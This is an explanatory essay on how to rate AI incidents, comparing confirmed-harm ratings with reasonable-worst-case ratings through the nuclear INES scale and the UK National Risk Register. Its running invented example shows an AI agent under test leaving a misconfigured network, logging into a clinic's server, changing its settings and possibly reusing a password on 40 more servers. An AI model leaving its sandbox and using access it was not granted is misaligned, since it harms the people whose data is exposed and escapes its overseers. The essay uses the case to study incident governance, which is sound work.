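# Rating the Severity of AI Incidents: Confirmed Harm or the Reasonable Worst Case

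## Two ways to decide how serious an incident is

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system harms people, property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared laws and public databases and found that their definitions differ on whether an event that only came close to harm also counts. People who handle or record incidents often give each one a severity level, a step on an ordered scale of seriousness. Nuclear authorities have rated nuclear events this way since 1990.

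People often need to know an incident's severity level before all the facts are known. They can rate either the harm that evidence already confirms or the worst outcome that is still plausible, and the two ratings can differ greatly.

### One incident, two levels

In an invented case, a company tests an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) on a Monday in what should be a closed network. A configuration mistake has left the network connected to the internet. By evening, the company's security staff have established that the agent left the test environment, logged in to a server that a small medical clinic rents from a hosting firm, and changed some settings, which the clinic can restore. The same password would also have opened the servers of 40 other clinics, which together hold records on about three million patients. Six hours of logs are missing, so nobody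 knows whether the agent used the password again.

The company's five-level scale is also invented, but its Level 4 thresholds come from a real scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts. Level 4 ("Severe") begins at a privacy breach affecting more than a million people or a direct financial loss of $100 million.

| Level | What it takes | Staff's estimate, on Monday evening, of the chance that the incident is at least this serious |
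|---|---|---|
| 1 | No effect outside the company | 100% |
| 2 | One outside organisation affected, damage reversible | 100% |
| 3 | Several outside organisations affected | 15% |
| 4 | Private records of over a million people exposed, or losses above $100 million | 10% |
| 5 | Losses above $10 billion | 0.1% |

The confirmed-evidence rule rates an event by the harm or release that evidence shows has already happened, which gives Level 2. The worst-case rule rates it by the worst outcome that is still plausible given current evidence, which gives Level 4.

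The worst case here is not Level 5, because the staff have found nothing that points to it, and a usable worst-case rule has to leave out what is merely conceivable. What remains is usually called the reasonable worst case. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk once highly unlikely extremes are excluded. *Science and policy in extremis* (2020), a London School of Economics essay on Britain's pandemic advice, defines a scenario as "reasonable" if the advisers regard it as a serious possibility, and "worst-case" if it lies at the pessimistic end of those possibilities.

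Now suppose someone finds the missing logs on Friday, and they show that the agent entered all 40 servers on Monday afternoon and copied everything. The incident had been at Level 4 since Monday, but under the confirmed-evidence rule it was rated Level 2 until Friday. The lag, which is the time between an event reaching a severity level and someone rating it at that level, was four days.

If instead the agent used the password once and never again, the worst-case rule has kept a Level 4 rating on a Level 2 event for most of a week, which is a false alarm. One false alarm is only a nuisance, but when ratings are too high so often that the high levels stop meaning anything, the result is inflation. That could happen quickly. If the staff's 10% estimate is right, ten incidents like this one would produce ten Level 4 ratings, and on average nine of them would have to be lowered.

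A rating can also be late in a way that lag does not measure. If the agent had still been running on Monday night and had entered the other servers on Tuesday, a Level 2 rating would have described Monday's harm correctly and with no lag, but it would have given the hosting firm little reason to change its passwords that night.

Under either rule, the company's Monday level is a provisional rating, an early rating based on incomplete information that the company expects to revise. Calling the rating provisional does not determine which rule the company should use.

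### Severity, likelihood and confidence

Severity is how bad an outcome is, likelihood is how probable it is, and confidence is how good the evidence for those judgements is. In conversation people tend not to distinguish the three, so "this is a serious one" can mean any of them.

Risk assessors rate impact and likelihood separately. The UK government places each national risk on a grid with impact on one axis and likelihood on the other. A future pandemic and a nationwide power failure both count as catastrophic in impact, but officials put the pandemic's likelihood at 5–25% over five years and describe the power failure as unlikely. The research group MIT FutureTech also separated the two for AI, asking experts to spread 100 points across five levels of harm for each risk, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*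 for the 2023 UK risk register includes a separate confidence rating, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside factors that could shift the scores.

The confirmed-evidence rule and the worst-case rule both appear to be about severity alone. In fact each has a likelihood folded into one of its words. "Confirmed" means a probability close to 1. "Plausible" means some much lower probability, which users of the rule seldom state. Both rules can therefore be written as one formula with a different cut-off, *p*:

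*Rating = the highest level L for which P(severity ≥ L, given the evidence) ≥ p*

With the figures in the table, a cut-off of 95% gives Level 2, 12% gives Level 3, and 5% gives Level 4. A cut-off of 0.05%, which would exclude almost nothing, gives Level 5. So two people who both say they are rating the reasonable worst case can agree on every fact and still differ by a level or more. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) takes a middle position in *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), which advises nuclear authorities to base a provisional rating on the best judgement of the final outcome. That is closer to a cut-off of 50%, which gives Level 2 in the invented case.

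The formula leaves out how confident the staff are in their estimate. Their 10% might rest on a careful reconstruction of how the agent behaved in earlier tests, or it might be a quick guess. The rating is the same either way, but the guess is much more likely to change when new evidence arrives. If half the missing logs are recovered and show nothing wrong, the worst case becomes less likely but no less severe, and the staff have better grounds for their estimate. "Level 4" alone doesn't show how severe the worst case is, how likely it is, or how confident the staff are.

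### What people use a level for

Severity levels have three conflicting uses: telling the public how serious an event is, triggering a response, and keeping records for later comparison.

The best-known scale for informing the public is INES, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. It has seven levels, and the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* page describes each as about ten times as severe as the one below. Most people will take in little beyond the number, so it should come early and not change later. Neither rule guarantees both. The IAEA's 2014 guidance warns that raising a low provisional rating damages trust, and so does reducing a high one. If the company in the invented case announces Level 2 on Monday and Level 4 on Friday, it will look as though it hid something. If it instead goes from Level 4 to Level 2, three million patients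 will have worried for four days about records that nobody accessed.

The worst-case rule is appealing when a severity rating triggers a response. PagerDuty makes software for alerting engineers, and its instruction page *Severity Levels* has the heading "Always Assume The Worst". It tells engineers who cannot decide between two levels to take the higher one and leave the argument for the review afterwards. This makes sense there because each level is tied to a set of actions, such as paging an incident commander, and people can stand down again after losing some hours. PagerDuty's example also involves two neighbouring levels, which is a smaller jump than going from Level 2 to Level 4 on a 10% chance.

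Governments consider more than severity when deciding how far to escalate an emergency. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK central government's crisis manual, uses a legal definition of an emergency as something that "causes or may cause" serious damage, so officials can act before the damage occurs. Whether an emergency stays with local responders or goes up to a lead department or the Cabinet Office's crisis machinery (known as COBR) depends on its impact, complexity and context, and on the outside scrutiny it attracts. Evidence that a hostile state is interfering in a general election could bring in central government at once, regardless of the measured harm. For nuclear emergencies, the IAEA advises against using a rating on INES, the nuclear event scale, to decide on emergency action, because responders need to prevent harm and ratings are made in hindsight.

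A researcher who wants to know whether AI incidents are getting worse can wait for the facts, but needs every event rated in the same way. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the incidents in a public database on a five-level scale, from Negligible to Catastrophic, in each of 13 categories of harm. The confirmed-evidence rule suits this work. If raters used the worst outcome that seemed plausible on the day, the ratings would reflect missing information as well as harm, and an incident with missing logs would rank above an identical incident with good ones. The drawback of the confirmed-evidence rule is that an event with no reported harm of a given type is rated Negligible for that type, however close it came to causing such harm.

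A single severity rating will probably serve some of its users badly. On Monday night, the person running the response wants Level 4 so that the hosting firm changes 41 passwords before morning. The press officer wants a rating that won't have to change that week, and whoever keeps the database would rather have no rating until Friday. Incentives make this problem worse. The IAEA has found that some nuclear operators treat INES ratings as performance indicators. It cautions that the more they do so, the more pressure there may be to justify a lower rating and the more time goes into arguing about it. It also sees a risk that a regulator might assign a higher rating than the event justifies.

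The agency counts the single number among the strengths of INES because it helps people with no technical background understand how serious an event is. That is a good reason to give the public one number, but a weaker reason to make responders and archivists use the same number.

### Where INES and the UK method do not fit the contrast

INES and the UK's reasonable worst case are practical examples of the confirmed-evidence rule and the worst-case rule, respectively, each with a qualification.

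INES also counts potential harm. Most of the events that nuclear authorities deal with are failures of equipment or procedure that hurt nobody, and rating them only by actual consequences would put them all at the bottom of the scale. The IAEA's user's manual (2009) therefore lets raters assign a higher level when safeguards were weakened, but only up to Level 3. Levels 4 to 7 require actual consequences.

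In INES, though, a rater assesses potential harm by taking a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and working out how much protection was left. The worst-case rule deals with an outcome that nobody knows yet, so the two approaches differ once the facts are known. Suppose raters learn from Friday's logs that the first report was mistaken and that the clinic's own defences blocked the agent. A harmful outcome is no longer plausible, so the worst-case rating drops to Level 1, the same as the confirmed-evidence rating. Only a scale with a separate allowance for near misses would rate the event any higher.

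AI incidents of this sort have already occurred. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) checked ten incidents against criteria for deciding which ones need an international response. In one, a platform for AI agents had left a database exposed. The resulting harm rated only 2 to 3 on their five-level scale, but it could have reached 4 to 5 if someone had exploited the weakness. The case met a criterion written for near misses, which triggered an alert, one step below full escalation. Few such events are likely to be recorded because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

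The UK's reasonable worst cases are planning scenarios that officials normally write before anything has happened, so that hospitals, utilities and local authorities know what to prepare for. Using one to rate a live event goes beyond that purpose, and the probabilities used for planning no longer apply. Under a Cabinet Office method paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the national assessment generally includes a risk if it has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. That threshold concerns incidents that have not yet begun. Rating a live incident requires estimating how likely it is to turn into its worst version now that it has started, and that estimate can change by the hour.

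Mistakes in planning and in rating also have different consequences. According to the LSE essay, these scenarios seem to rest on the principle that whoever plans for the reasonable worst case will be as well prepared as possible for anything milder. That is a fair argument about hospital beds, since a planner who overestimates demand is left with spare beds. But an official who rates an incident too high has told the public something that turned out to be wrong.

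British advisers have written reasonable worst cases during an emergency. The *Reasonable Worst-Case Planning Scenario* (29 March 2020) set out one for Covid-19 alongside an optimistic case. SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, agreed both. Even during the emergency, the document was meant to help departments plan. It described its contents as "scenarios, not predictions", and its assumptions were to change with the scientific advice.

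## How the nuclear event scale turns evidence into a level

Officials rate nuclear events using the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), which the agency calls the 2008 edition. According to the IAEA (2018), participants from 51 member states met that April to review the agency's draft revision of the manual, which accounted for the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi and updated the technical data behind the criteria. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, directs its staff to rate events by the 2008 edition.

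On INES, Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". An event with no safety significance is rated Level 0, below the scale. The designers wanted a clear distance between the 1986 Chernobyl accident, at Level 7, and anything smaller or more local. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States is therefore rated Level 5, and an event in which radiation kills one person is rated Level 4. The IAEA intends the scale only for civil safety events, not for security events or malicious acts. This is a large gap for anyone who wants to copy the scale for AI, because people often misuse AI systems on purpose.

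### Three tests

A rater applies three tests to each event:

- People and the environment: how much radioactive material escaped, and what doses people received.
- Radiological barriers and controls: how much damage or contamination there was inside a major facility, for example a melted reactor core.
- Defence in depth: how far the layers of safety provisions failed, even if nothing came of it.

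Each test that applies produces a level, and the highest level becomes the rating. The levels are not averaged, so better results on the other tests cannot lower the rating.

An accident can rate higher on the doses people received than on the amount of radioactive material released, as in one of the IAEA's worked examples, which is based on a real accident. Two people broke into an abandoned radiotherapy clinic, took a machine part for scrap and ruptured the capsule of radioactive caesium inside it. Eight people developed radiation sickness and four died. The capsule held 51 terabecquerels of caesium-137 (51 trillion radioactive decays per second), about 2.5 times the amount the agency treats as dangerous if dispersed. The release criterion for such sources requires more than 250 times the dangerous amount for Level 4, so the release alone would have put the accident far below that level.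 Under the dose criterion, a single death gives Level 4 and more than three deaths add a level, so the accident counts as Level 5.

When it is uncertain whether particular people were exposed, the agency tells raters to reconstruct the likely scenario and estimate the probable doses. In another example, a technician tested a hospital radiotherapy machine by pointing the beam at the ceiling, unaware that an electrician was working above it. The event is rated Level 2, although the electrician was only "probably exposed". So INES mostly follows the confirmed-evidence rule, but its standard of confirmation for things that have already happened is closer to "more likely than not" than to certainty.

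### Measuring a release

For Levels 4 to 7, the main measure of an accident's effect on the public is the quantity of radioactive material released. Doses are less suitable because they depend on how well the authorities respond. If a quick evacuation kept doses small after a very large release, a rating based on doses would make the accident look minor and leave out the contaminated land.

The upper levels therefore measure how much radioactive material escaped more than the harm it caused. In its 2014 guidance, the IAEA suggests telling the public that Level 7 does not imply a high chance of deaths from cancer. People rating AI incidents face the same choice. They can count the records an agent copied, or wait to find out whether anyone misused them.

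The IAEA defines each level by a range of releases to the atmosphere, expressed as an equivalent quantity of iodine-131.

| Level | Release in words (TBq of iodine-131 equivalent) | Suggested boundaries | Protective action the agency expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tens to hundreds | Up to about 500 | Probably none, apart from local food controls |
| 5 | Hundreds to thousands | About 500 to 5,000 | Probably some, such as local sheltering or evacuation |
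| 6 | Thousands to tens of thousands | About 5,000 to 50,000 | Very likely sheltering and evacuation |
| 7 | More than several tens of thousands | Above about 50,000 | Very likely sheltering and evacuation, with health effects possibly in more than one country |

The official definitions use words because the agency considered precise numbers inappropriate when early estimates of a release can only be approximate. It put the boundaries of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 in a footnote to help countries interpret the words consistently.

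A real release is a mixture of isotopes, and a terabecquerel of one can be far more harmful than a terabecquerel of another. Raters therefore multiply the activity of each isotope by a conversion factor and add up the results:

*Iodine-131 equivalent = sum over isotopes of (activity released × conversion factor)*

Each isotope's factor is the number of terabecquerels of iodine-131 that would lead to the same effective dose as one terabecquerel of that isotope. Effective dose measures the overall risk that radiation poses to the body. Iodine-131 has a factor of 1, caesium-137 has 40, strontium-90 has 20 and plutonium-239 has 10,000. Tritium has 0.02, and the noble gases count as zero. The agency calls the choice of iodine-131 as the reference "somewhat arbitrary". Iodine-131 was one of the more significant isotopes in the power plant accidents for which experts first designed the scale.

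The factor depends on the situation as well as the isotope. For airborne contamination inside a building, the factor for caesium-137 is 0.6 rather than 40. This is probably because caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, compared with eight days for iodine-131, so caesium that settles on open land keeps exposing people long after the iodine has gone. Transport accidents and radiation sources such as the caesium capsule have separate rules, and raters assess spills into water by the doses they cause.

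The agency's fifth worked example is a fire in an air-cooled reactor that made plutonium, which resembles the 1957 fire at Windscale in England. Investigators estimated that the fire released 500 to 700 TBq of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 TBq of caesium-137. The calculation is:

- Low estimate: 500 + (40 × 20) = 1,300 TBq
- High estimate: 700 + (40 × 40) = 2,300 TBq

Both results lie between 500 and 5,000 TBq, so the fire is a Level 5 event. Caesium made up about 5% of the activity but more than half of the total after conversion. A rater who measured the iodine but missed the caesium would have calculated a total of 500 to 700 TBq, barely above the minimum for Level 5.

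The level is also fairly robust. The fire would reach Level 6 only if the high estimate more than doubled, and would drop to Level 4 only if the low estimate fell by more than half. Because each band is ten times as wide as the one below, raters can often settle on a level while the size of the release is still uncertain by a factor of two. The wide bands help less when nobody knows whether there has been a large release at all, because the possible levels may then be several steps apart.

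The scale ends at Level 7, so releases of very different sizes can get the same rating. The worked example based on Chernobyl comes to 5.4 million TBq, more than a hundred times the boundary for Level 7, but an accident that released 60,000 TBq would also be rated Level 7. If the levels continued upwards in tenfold steps, the Chernobyl example would be at Level 9.

### Core damage without a large release

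A reactor core can melt while the containment building around it holds nearly all the radioactive material. Such an event may not rate at all if it is judged only by release and dose. If it is judged as a failure of defence in depth, it could reach Level 3 at most, the same as a near miss in which nothing melted. The IAEA considered that too low, and the test for barriers and controls exists largely to correct it.

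The test depends on how much of the core's radioactive material has escaped from the fuel, whether or not it left the building. More than about 0.1% gives Level 4. More than a few per cent, or the melting of more than a few per cent of the fuel, gives Level 5, the highest rating under this test. The test applies only at licensed facilities where a release of Level 5 or above is physically possible, however unlikely.

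Three worked examples show the range:

| What happened to the fuel | Effect outside the plant | Level from the barriers test |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 of 3,400 fuel rods failed without melting; about 0.06% of the core's radioactive material escaped into the coolant | No release | 0 |
| About half the fuel pins failed without significant melting; about 0.5% escaped from the fuel | Release equivalent to 42 TBq of iodine-131; nobody received more than 1 millisievert | 4 |
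| More than 10% of the fuel melted | Containment intact; highest possible dose outside the site 0.8 millisieverts | 5 |

A millisievert is a small dose. The manual's threshold for rating a single exposed member of the public at Level 2 is 10 millisieverts. The last example follows the course of the accident at Three Mile Island. It has the same rating as the plutonium reactor fire and the four deaths from the caesium capsule, although nobody received a dose above the legal limit.

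The agency classes core damage as an "actual consequence", which stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase. It rates core damage highly partly because harm to people outside has become more likely. But the damage itself is a fact about the reactor that engineers can look for, so a rater can go above Level 3 without forecasting whether the containment will hold.

Engineers cannot see inside a damaged core, so they have to infer even this fact. The agency asks operators and regulators to agree in advance on measurable signs of fuel damage, such as radioactivity in the coolant or radiation readings inside the containment. Under the IAEA's 2014 guidance, raters should lean towards Level 5 rather than Level 4 if they are reasonably confident that cooling has failed across the core, because most of the fuel is then likely to melt.

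An AI scale could use the same method. In the invented case of the agent that got into a clinic's server, staff knew on Monday that the agent had left its test network and held a password that opened 40 other servers. A test for broken barriers could have used those facts to raise the rating above Level 2, without anyone guessing what the missing logs contained. But someone would have had to decide beforehand which broken barriers deserve which level, and AI has no equivalent of the measured core inventory that makes the nuclear thresholds workable.

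### Near misses and the Level 3 cap

The defence-in-depth test covers events in which some safety provisions failed but others prevented any harm. For an operating reactor, the IAEA asks whether anything challenged the safety provisions, how badly they had degraded and, if nothing challenged them, how likely a challenge was. For a shut-down reactor and most other facilities, the rater first works out the worst consequences if every provision failed, then counts the independent safety layers still in place and assigns a lower level when more of them remained.

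The rater can add one level for problems that counting the layers would miss. These are failures with a common cause, which can disable several layers at once, and faults in procedures or in the organisation's safety culture.

This part of INES comes closest to the worst-case rule, since raters have to imagine an accident that did not happen. The agency caps these ratings at Level 3 because the events involve only an increased likelihood of an accident. An event can reach Level 3 only if the failure of every safety provision could have caused an accident at Level 5, 6 or 7. The maximum is lower for smaller hazards, such as the transport of a small medical source.

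Capping near misses at Level 3 protects the meaning of the upper levels. An event rated Level 4 or higher must involve actual physical consequences, such as a release, a serious exposure or a damaged core, so no near miss can outrank an accident that killed someone. The cap also limits the effect of bad judgement. Two experts may disagree by a factor of a hundred about how close a plant came to disaster, but neither estimate can raise the event above Level 3. Without the cap, almost any serious fault at a large reactor could be presented as a potential Level 7, and the inflation that follows from the worst-case rule would be hard to avoid.

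The cap hides the size of the accident that was avoided. A fault that could have led to a Level 5 accident and one that could have led to a Level 7 accident can both be rated Level 3, although the Level 7 accident would have been about a hundred times as severe. The cap also hides differences in likelihood once the last layer is in doubt. If each level is taken as ten times as severe as the one below, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a Level 7 accident has the same expected severity as a Level 3 event that is certain to happen. At a 1% chance, the expected severity is that of Level 5, but the rating stays at Level 3. The steps are only approximately tenfold, so these figures are rough, but the approximation is too small to explain the gap.

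This loss is tolerable once an event is over, because investigators can describe the near miss in a report. During an event, the cap applies to an accident that could still happen, so readers cannot tell from the rating whether a plant is out of danger or hours from a meltdown.

### Rating an event that is not over

The IAEA wants ratings quickly because people speculate when officials say nothing. It encourages countries to share information about events at Level 2 or above internationally within 24 hours if possible. A provisional rating should be based on the judgement of people who understand the event, and if the final rating differs, the difference should be explained.

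While a large release is only a possibility, raters are expected under the manual to base the provisional level on what has happened so far, using every criterion. They may therefore estimate past events when the facts are uncertain, as with the electrician above the ceiling, but they are not expected to factor in what might happen next.

Suppose a reactor loses all cooling at noon. By evening a tenth of the core has melted, and the next morning the containment fails and releases the equivalent of 60,000 TBq of iodine-131. A rater who follows the manual could issue Level 3 at noon, Level 5 in the evening and Level 7 in the morning. Each rating would be correct when issued, and the lag could be zero throughout. But people living nearby would have heard "Level 3" when they had the most time to leave.

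The IAEA's 2014 guidance would lead to a different answer because it tells countries to base a provisional rating on their best judgement of the final outcome. If engineers at noon thought the core had a 70% chance of melting, their best judgement would be at least Level 5. If they thought the chance was 30%, both documents would lead to Level 3. The 2014 guidance leaves the detailed rating method to the manual and does not reconcile the two instructions, so a national official could defend either rating in the 70% case.

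Its annex on evolving severe accidents suggests a partial solution, which is to publish a bound or a range instead of a single level. Officials who know a core has melted but not how much radioactive material has escaped can say the event is "at least Level 5". They can say "Level 3 or 4" when those are the probable outcomes, and an early statement that an event is no higher than Level 2 can stop rumours. When the possible levels range from 3 to 7, as they did in the first days at Fukushima, the agency suggests it may be better to say only "at least Level 3". That wording is true whatever happens, but it omits the upper end of the range, which the public would most want to know about.

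The guidance also warns against ratings that are too high. Computer models can estimate a release from plant conditions or environmental samples, but many include pessimistic assumptions. These are sensible for designing a safety system, but they push a rating upwards. The agency therefore asks raters to examine the assumptions and avoid "excessive conservatism".

When officials change a provisional rating, they should say why. The accident may have developed further, new information may have arrived about an unchanged accident, or the first estimate may have been too pessimistic. Frequent changes can give the impression that nobody understands the situation. The agency recommends issuing a final rating only once officials are confident it will not change, and it lists a six-month limit as good practice.

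### Why the rating must not decide emergency action

Plants use separate emergency classes to decide on emergency action. The IAEA advises against using INES for this, mainly because a rating made in hindsight comes too late. Protective action works best before a release or shortly after it starts. The IAEA's 2014 guidance quotes advice that control room operators cannot predict the timing, size or duration of most severe releases. For the same reason, the guidance allows release models to be used for rating an event but not for deciding whom to evacuate.

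A rating also leaves out much of what responders need. The decision to evacuate a town depends on the state of the plant, the weather, how many people live there and how quickly they can leave. Two accidents with identical releases have the same INES level even if the wind carries one release out to sea and the other over a city.

A backward-looking scale is acceptable when emergency warnings do not depend on it. The NRC does not require US plants to use INES when they classify events or notify authorities outside the site, so a low early rating there need not delay a warning. A company that copied INES for AI incidents and had no other trigger for action would not have that protection.

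The emergency response does not determine the rating either. The IAEA's reasons are that emergency plans differ between countries and that authorities may take precautions that the actual release turns out not to justify. In the example where half the fuel pins failed, police immediately evacuated everyone within two kilometres of the plant. The event is rated Level 4 because of the damage to the fuel, and the rating would have been the same without the evacuation.

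## How the UK sets a reasonable worst case

Unlike INES raters, who start with an event that has already happened, British officials who assess national risks describe a bad event that could happen, then estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The results go into the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which is classified. The public version, the National Risk Register, is aimed at businesses, charities and others who plan for emergencies. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (July 2026), covers 95 risks.

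### From a scenario to a plan

Each risk has an owner, usually the department that handles the subject day to day. The health department, for instance, owns the pandemic risk. The owner first drafts a scenario detailed enough to score. One example is "Flooding of up to 360,000 properties for up to 14 days", which comes from a Cabinet Office method paper, apparently from 2016, that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released.

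Officials want the scenario to be "challenging yet plausible". In a later method paper, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also released, they ask risk owners to support it with evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent. Every risk gets a reasonable worst case so that officials can compare risks on the same basis. Otherwise one department might submit its best case and another its worst.

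The owner also leaves out the extremes. Under the 2016 method, officials considered three versions of each risk: the reasonable worst case, a milder and more likely "lower range", and a more damaging but less likely "upper range".

The government then scores each scenario for likelihood and impact. The register now measures impact in seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. According to the UK government's guide, the most severe consequences drive the overall score. This resembles INES, where the highest of the three tests sets the level.

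Panels of outside experts then challenge the owner's work. An independent chair leads each panel, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026). In the 2026 edition, officials raised the impact of a water supply failure to the top level because further analysis had shown much larger effects on essential services. A worst-case rating therefore depends partly on how thorough the analysis is.

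Finally, planners use the result to decide which risks need their own plan. According to the later method paper, risks in the red part of the grid are likely to need one, and planners can handle many others through general preparations for common consequences. The government also derives planning assumptions from the scenarios. In 2026, it assessed 23 response capabilities against them.

### The 2026 scales and the pandemic entry

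Both scores run from 1 to 5.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |

The likelihood of a non-malicious risk, such as a flood, is its chance of occurring in the next five years. For malicious risks, such as cyber attacks, the period is two years, because these threats can change much more quickly. The different periods make the two kinds of score hard to compare. Suppose a flood and a cyber attack each have a 2% chance of happening in any given year. The flood has about a 9.6% chance of happening over five years, which scores 4, while the attack has about a 4% chance over two years, which scores 3.

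The pandemic entry scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, where a 4 means a chance of roughly 1–6% a year. Its scenario assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms, although the true share could be higher or lower, according to the guide. In 2019, officials used the same share, equal to 32.8 million people, and assumed that one in 40 of them, or 820,000, would die.

It is less clear whether the 5–25% is the chance of any pandemic or only of one as bad as the scenario. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, reproduces a briefing that Matt Hancock received when he became health secretary in 2018. Officials told him that the chance of a flu pandemic was 3% a year, because there had been three in the 20th century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. The 3% includes mild pandemics. Over five years it comes to 14%, which would score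 4 on today's scale. If only one pandemic in three were as bad as the scenario, the five-year chance of the scenario would be just under 5%, which would score 3.

The guide to the national register defines likelihood only as "the chance of a risk occurring", which could mean the chance of the reasonable worst case or of any form of the risk. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), a separate assessment by health officials that uses a similar method, defines it as the chance that the reasonable worst case itself will occur within five years.

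The difference is crucial for a live incident, which has already begun, but even trained people can confuse the two probabilities. ADMLC (2014), a British committee on modelling how releases spread through the air, commissioned a study that included workshops on radiation accidents. In one, some participants received probabilities that applied only if a second release occurred, but treated them as if they applied whether or not it did.

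### How unlikely is too unlikely?

The guide's definition of a reasonable worst case excludes "highly unlikely extremes" but doesn't put a number on "highly unlikely". The method papers give a minimum probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for including a risk in the national assessment. The 2016 paper gives the minimum for hazards as 1 in 20,000 over five years, which is the same rate. (The later paper also gives the figure as 0.00001%, which must be a slip, since 1 in 100,000 is 0.001%.) Under an alternative test that doesn't use probability, officials can include a malicious attack if they have credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable to it.

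This minimum prevents an owner from choosing a scenario rarer than 1 in 100,000 a year, but it doesn't specify how close to the minimum the scenario should be. Volcanic eruptions in Iceland show how wide the range is. Slides from ADMLC (2020) put the chance of an explosive eruption at least as large as that of Grímsvötn in 1783 at about 1 in 111 a year, which is about 900 times the minimum. An owner could choose an eruption of that size, or a much larger and rarer one, and comply in either case.

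The slides also show that a single scenario leaves out information that an exceedance curve includes. The curve gives the chance of an eruption at least as large as any given size, while a reasonable worst case describes only one example.

A second ADMLC (2014) report quotes a definition of "reasonable" that offers a principle for choosing a cut-off. The reasonable worst case leaves out scenarios so improbable that planning for them would use a disproportionate amount of resources. On this view, the cut-off depends on the resources that preparation requires, and it makes sense to consider a rarer scenario if the precaution requires few. Applied to ratings, this means that someone must decide what a level will trigger before the level can have a sensible cut-off. For example, changing 41 passwords is worthwhile at a lower probability than shutting down a hosting firm.

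At two government workshops in July 2014, participants complained that the "reasonable" part was too subjective and called it a judgement call, according to results released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). They also had reservations about the alternatives, because some risks could not be given a probability and looking at the absolute worst case "could paralyse responders". Participants liked the existing method because it was simple, produced consensus and was easy to explain to ministers. They suggested, among other things, more guidance on what "reasonable" meant, but the later definitions still don't include a number.

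The expert panels can tell an owner that a scenario looks too mild or too extreme, but they have no agreed cut-off to check it against. A company that adopted the phrase "reasonable worst case" for AI incidents would have the same difficulty. It couldn't use the 1 in 100,000 figure as a cut-off, because that would put even the invented clinic incident at Level 5.

### A worst case that was too low

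Covid-19 exposed a different weakness. In the years before it, the national assessment had two reasonable worst cases for infectious disease in humans, one for pandemic influenza and one for another kind of new disease. The Inquiry compared the assumptions in three editions of the assessment.

| Edition | Deaths, pandemic influenza | Deaths, other new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
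| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

In the 2019 edition, the influenza scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths as the scenario for the other disease category, where the worst case was hundreds of deaths. There was no scenario in between, and a coronavirus pandemic belonged in the category with fewer deaths.

The health department had taken that worst case from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. Its expert committee on dangerous pathogens had described such an event as likely, but cautioned that nothing more could be estimated about its likelihood or impact. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry called the department's reliance on SARS alone a significant error. It rejected the argument that Covid-19 was an unforeseeable "black swan", because another coronavirus outbreak, on a pandemic scale, was foreseeable after SARS and the related disease MERS.

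The worst-case rule is supposed to err on the high side, but it does so only if the people who write the worst case think of the right one. Here they based it on the last outbreak, and their figure was far too low. Companies could easily repeat the mistake with AI, because a worst case based on past incidents will leave out what only newer systems can do.

The Inquiry concluded that the government had relied too much on a single pandemic scenario, influenza, and had assumed it would represent all the others. It recommended several scenarios for each risk, up to and beyond the reasonable worst case. The Royal Academy of Engineering had already given the government similar advice in September 2021, after reviewing the 2019 method. *Building resilience*, the Academy's published lessons, includes the example of Britain's electricity system operator, which plans with four scenarios for energy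 supply and demand up to 2050.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessment from 2016 to 2020, defended the single scenario at the Inquiry. She argued that nobody could reasonably plan for everything, so the system used risk assessment to identify the capabilities the country needed and then adapted them as events unfolded. She also said that her unit did not realistically have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. Her point about capacity is fair for an assessment with dozens of risks, but a third disease scenario would have been a small addition and could have covered the most important gap.

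The Academy also wanted decisions to depend less on likelihood, which is hard to estimate with confidence, and more on impact and the country's preparedness. The Inquiry agreed. The House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) had similarly criticised the existing process as biased against low-likelihood, high-impact risks. These are good reasons not to rank risks mainly by likelihood, but the definition of a reasonable worst case still has to include it, because an assessor who ignores likelihood has no way to exclude the extremes.

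### With or without a response

The Inquiry's second main criticism was that officials had planned to cope with a pandemic's effects and had given too little thought to preventing them. The influenza scenario left out any countermeasures because their effect would depend on the virus and was hard to predict. Hancock told the Inquiry that the register assumed large numbers of people would fall ill and did not mention action to stop it. Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He thought too little had gone into stopping a pandemic, but he also thought it sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails.

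The 2019 scenario for other new diseases, by contrast, assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Part of the large gap between the two death tolls may therefore come from assuming a successful response to one disease and no response to the other. The Inquiry found that the assessments did not always state or explain such assumptions.

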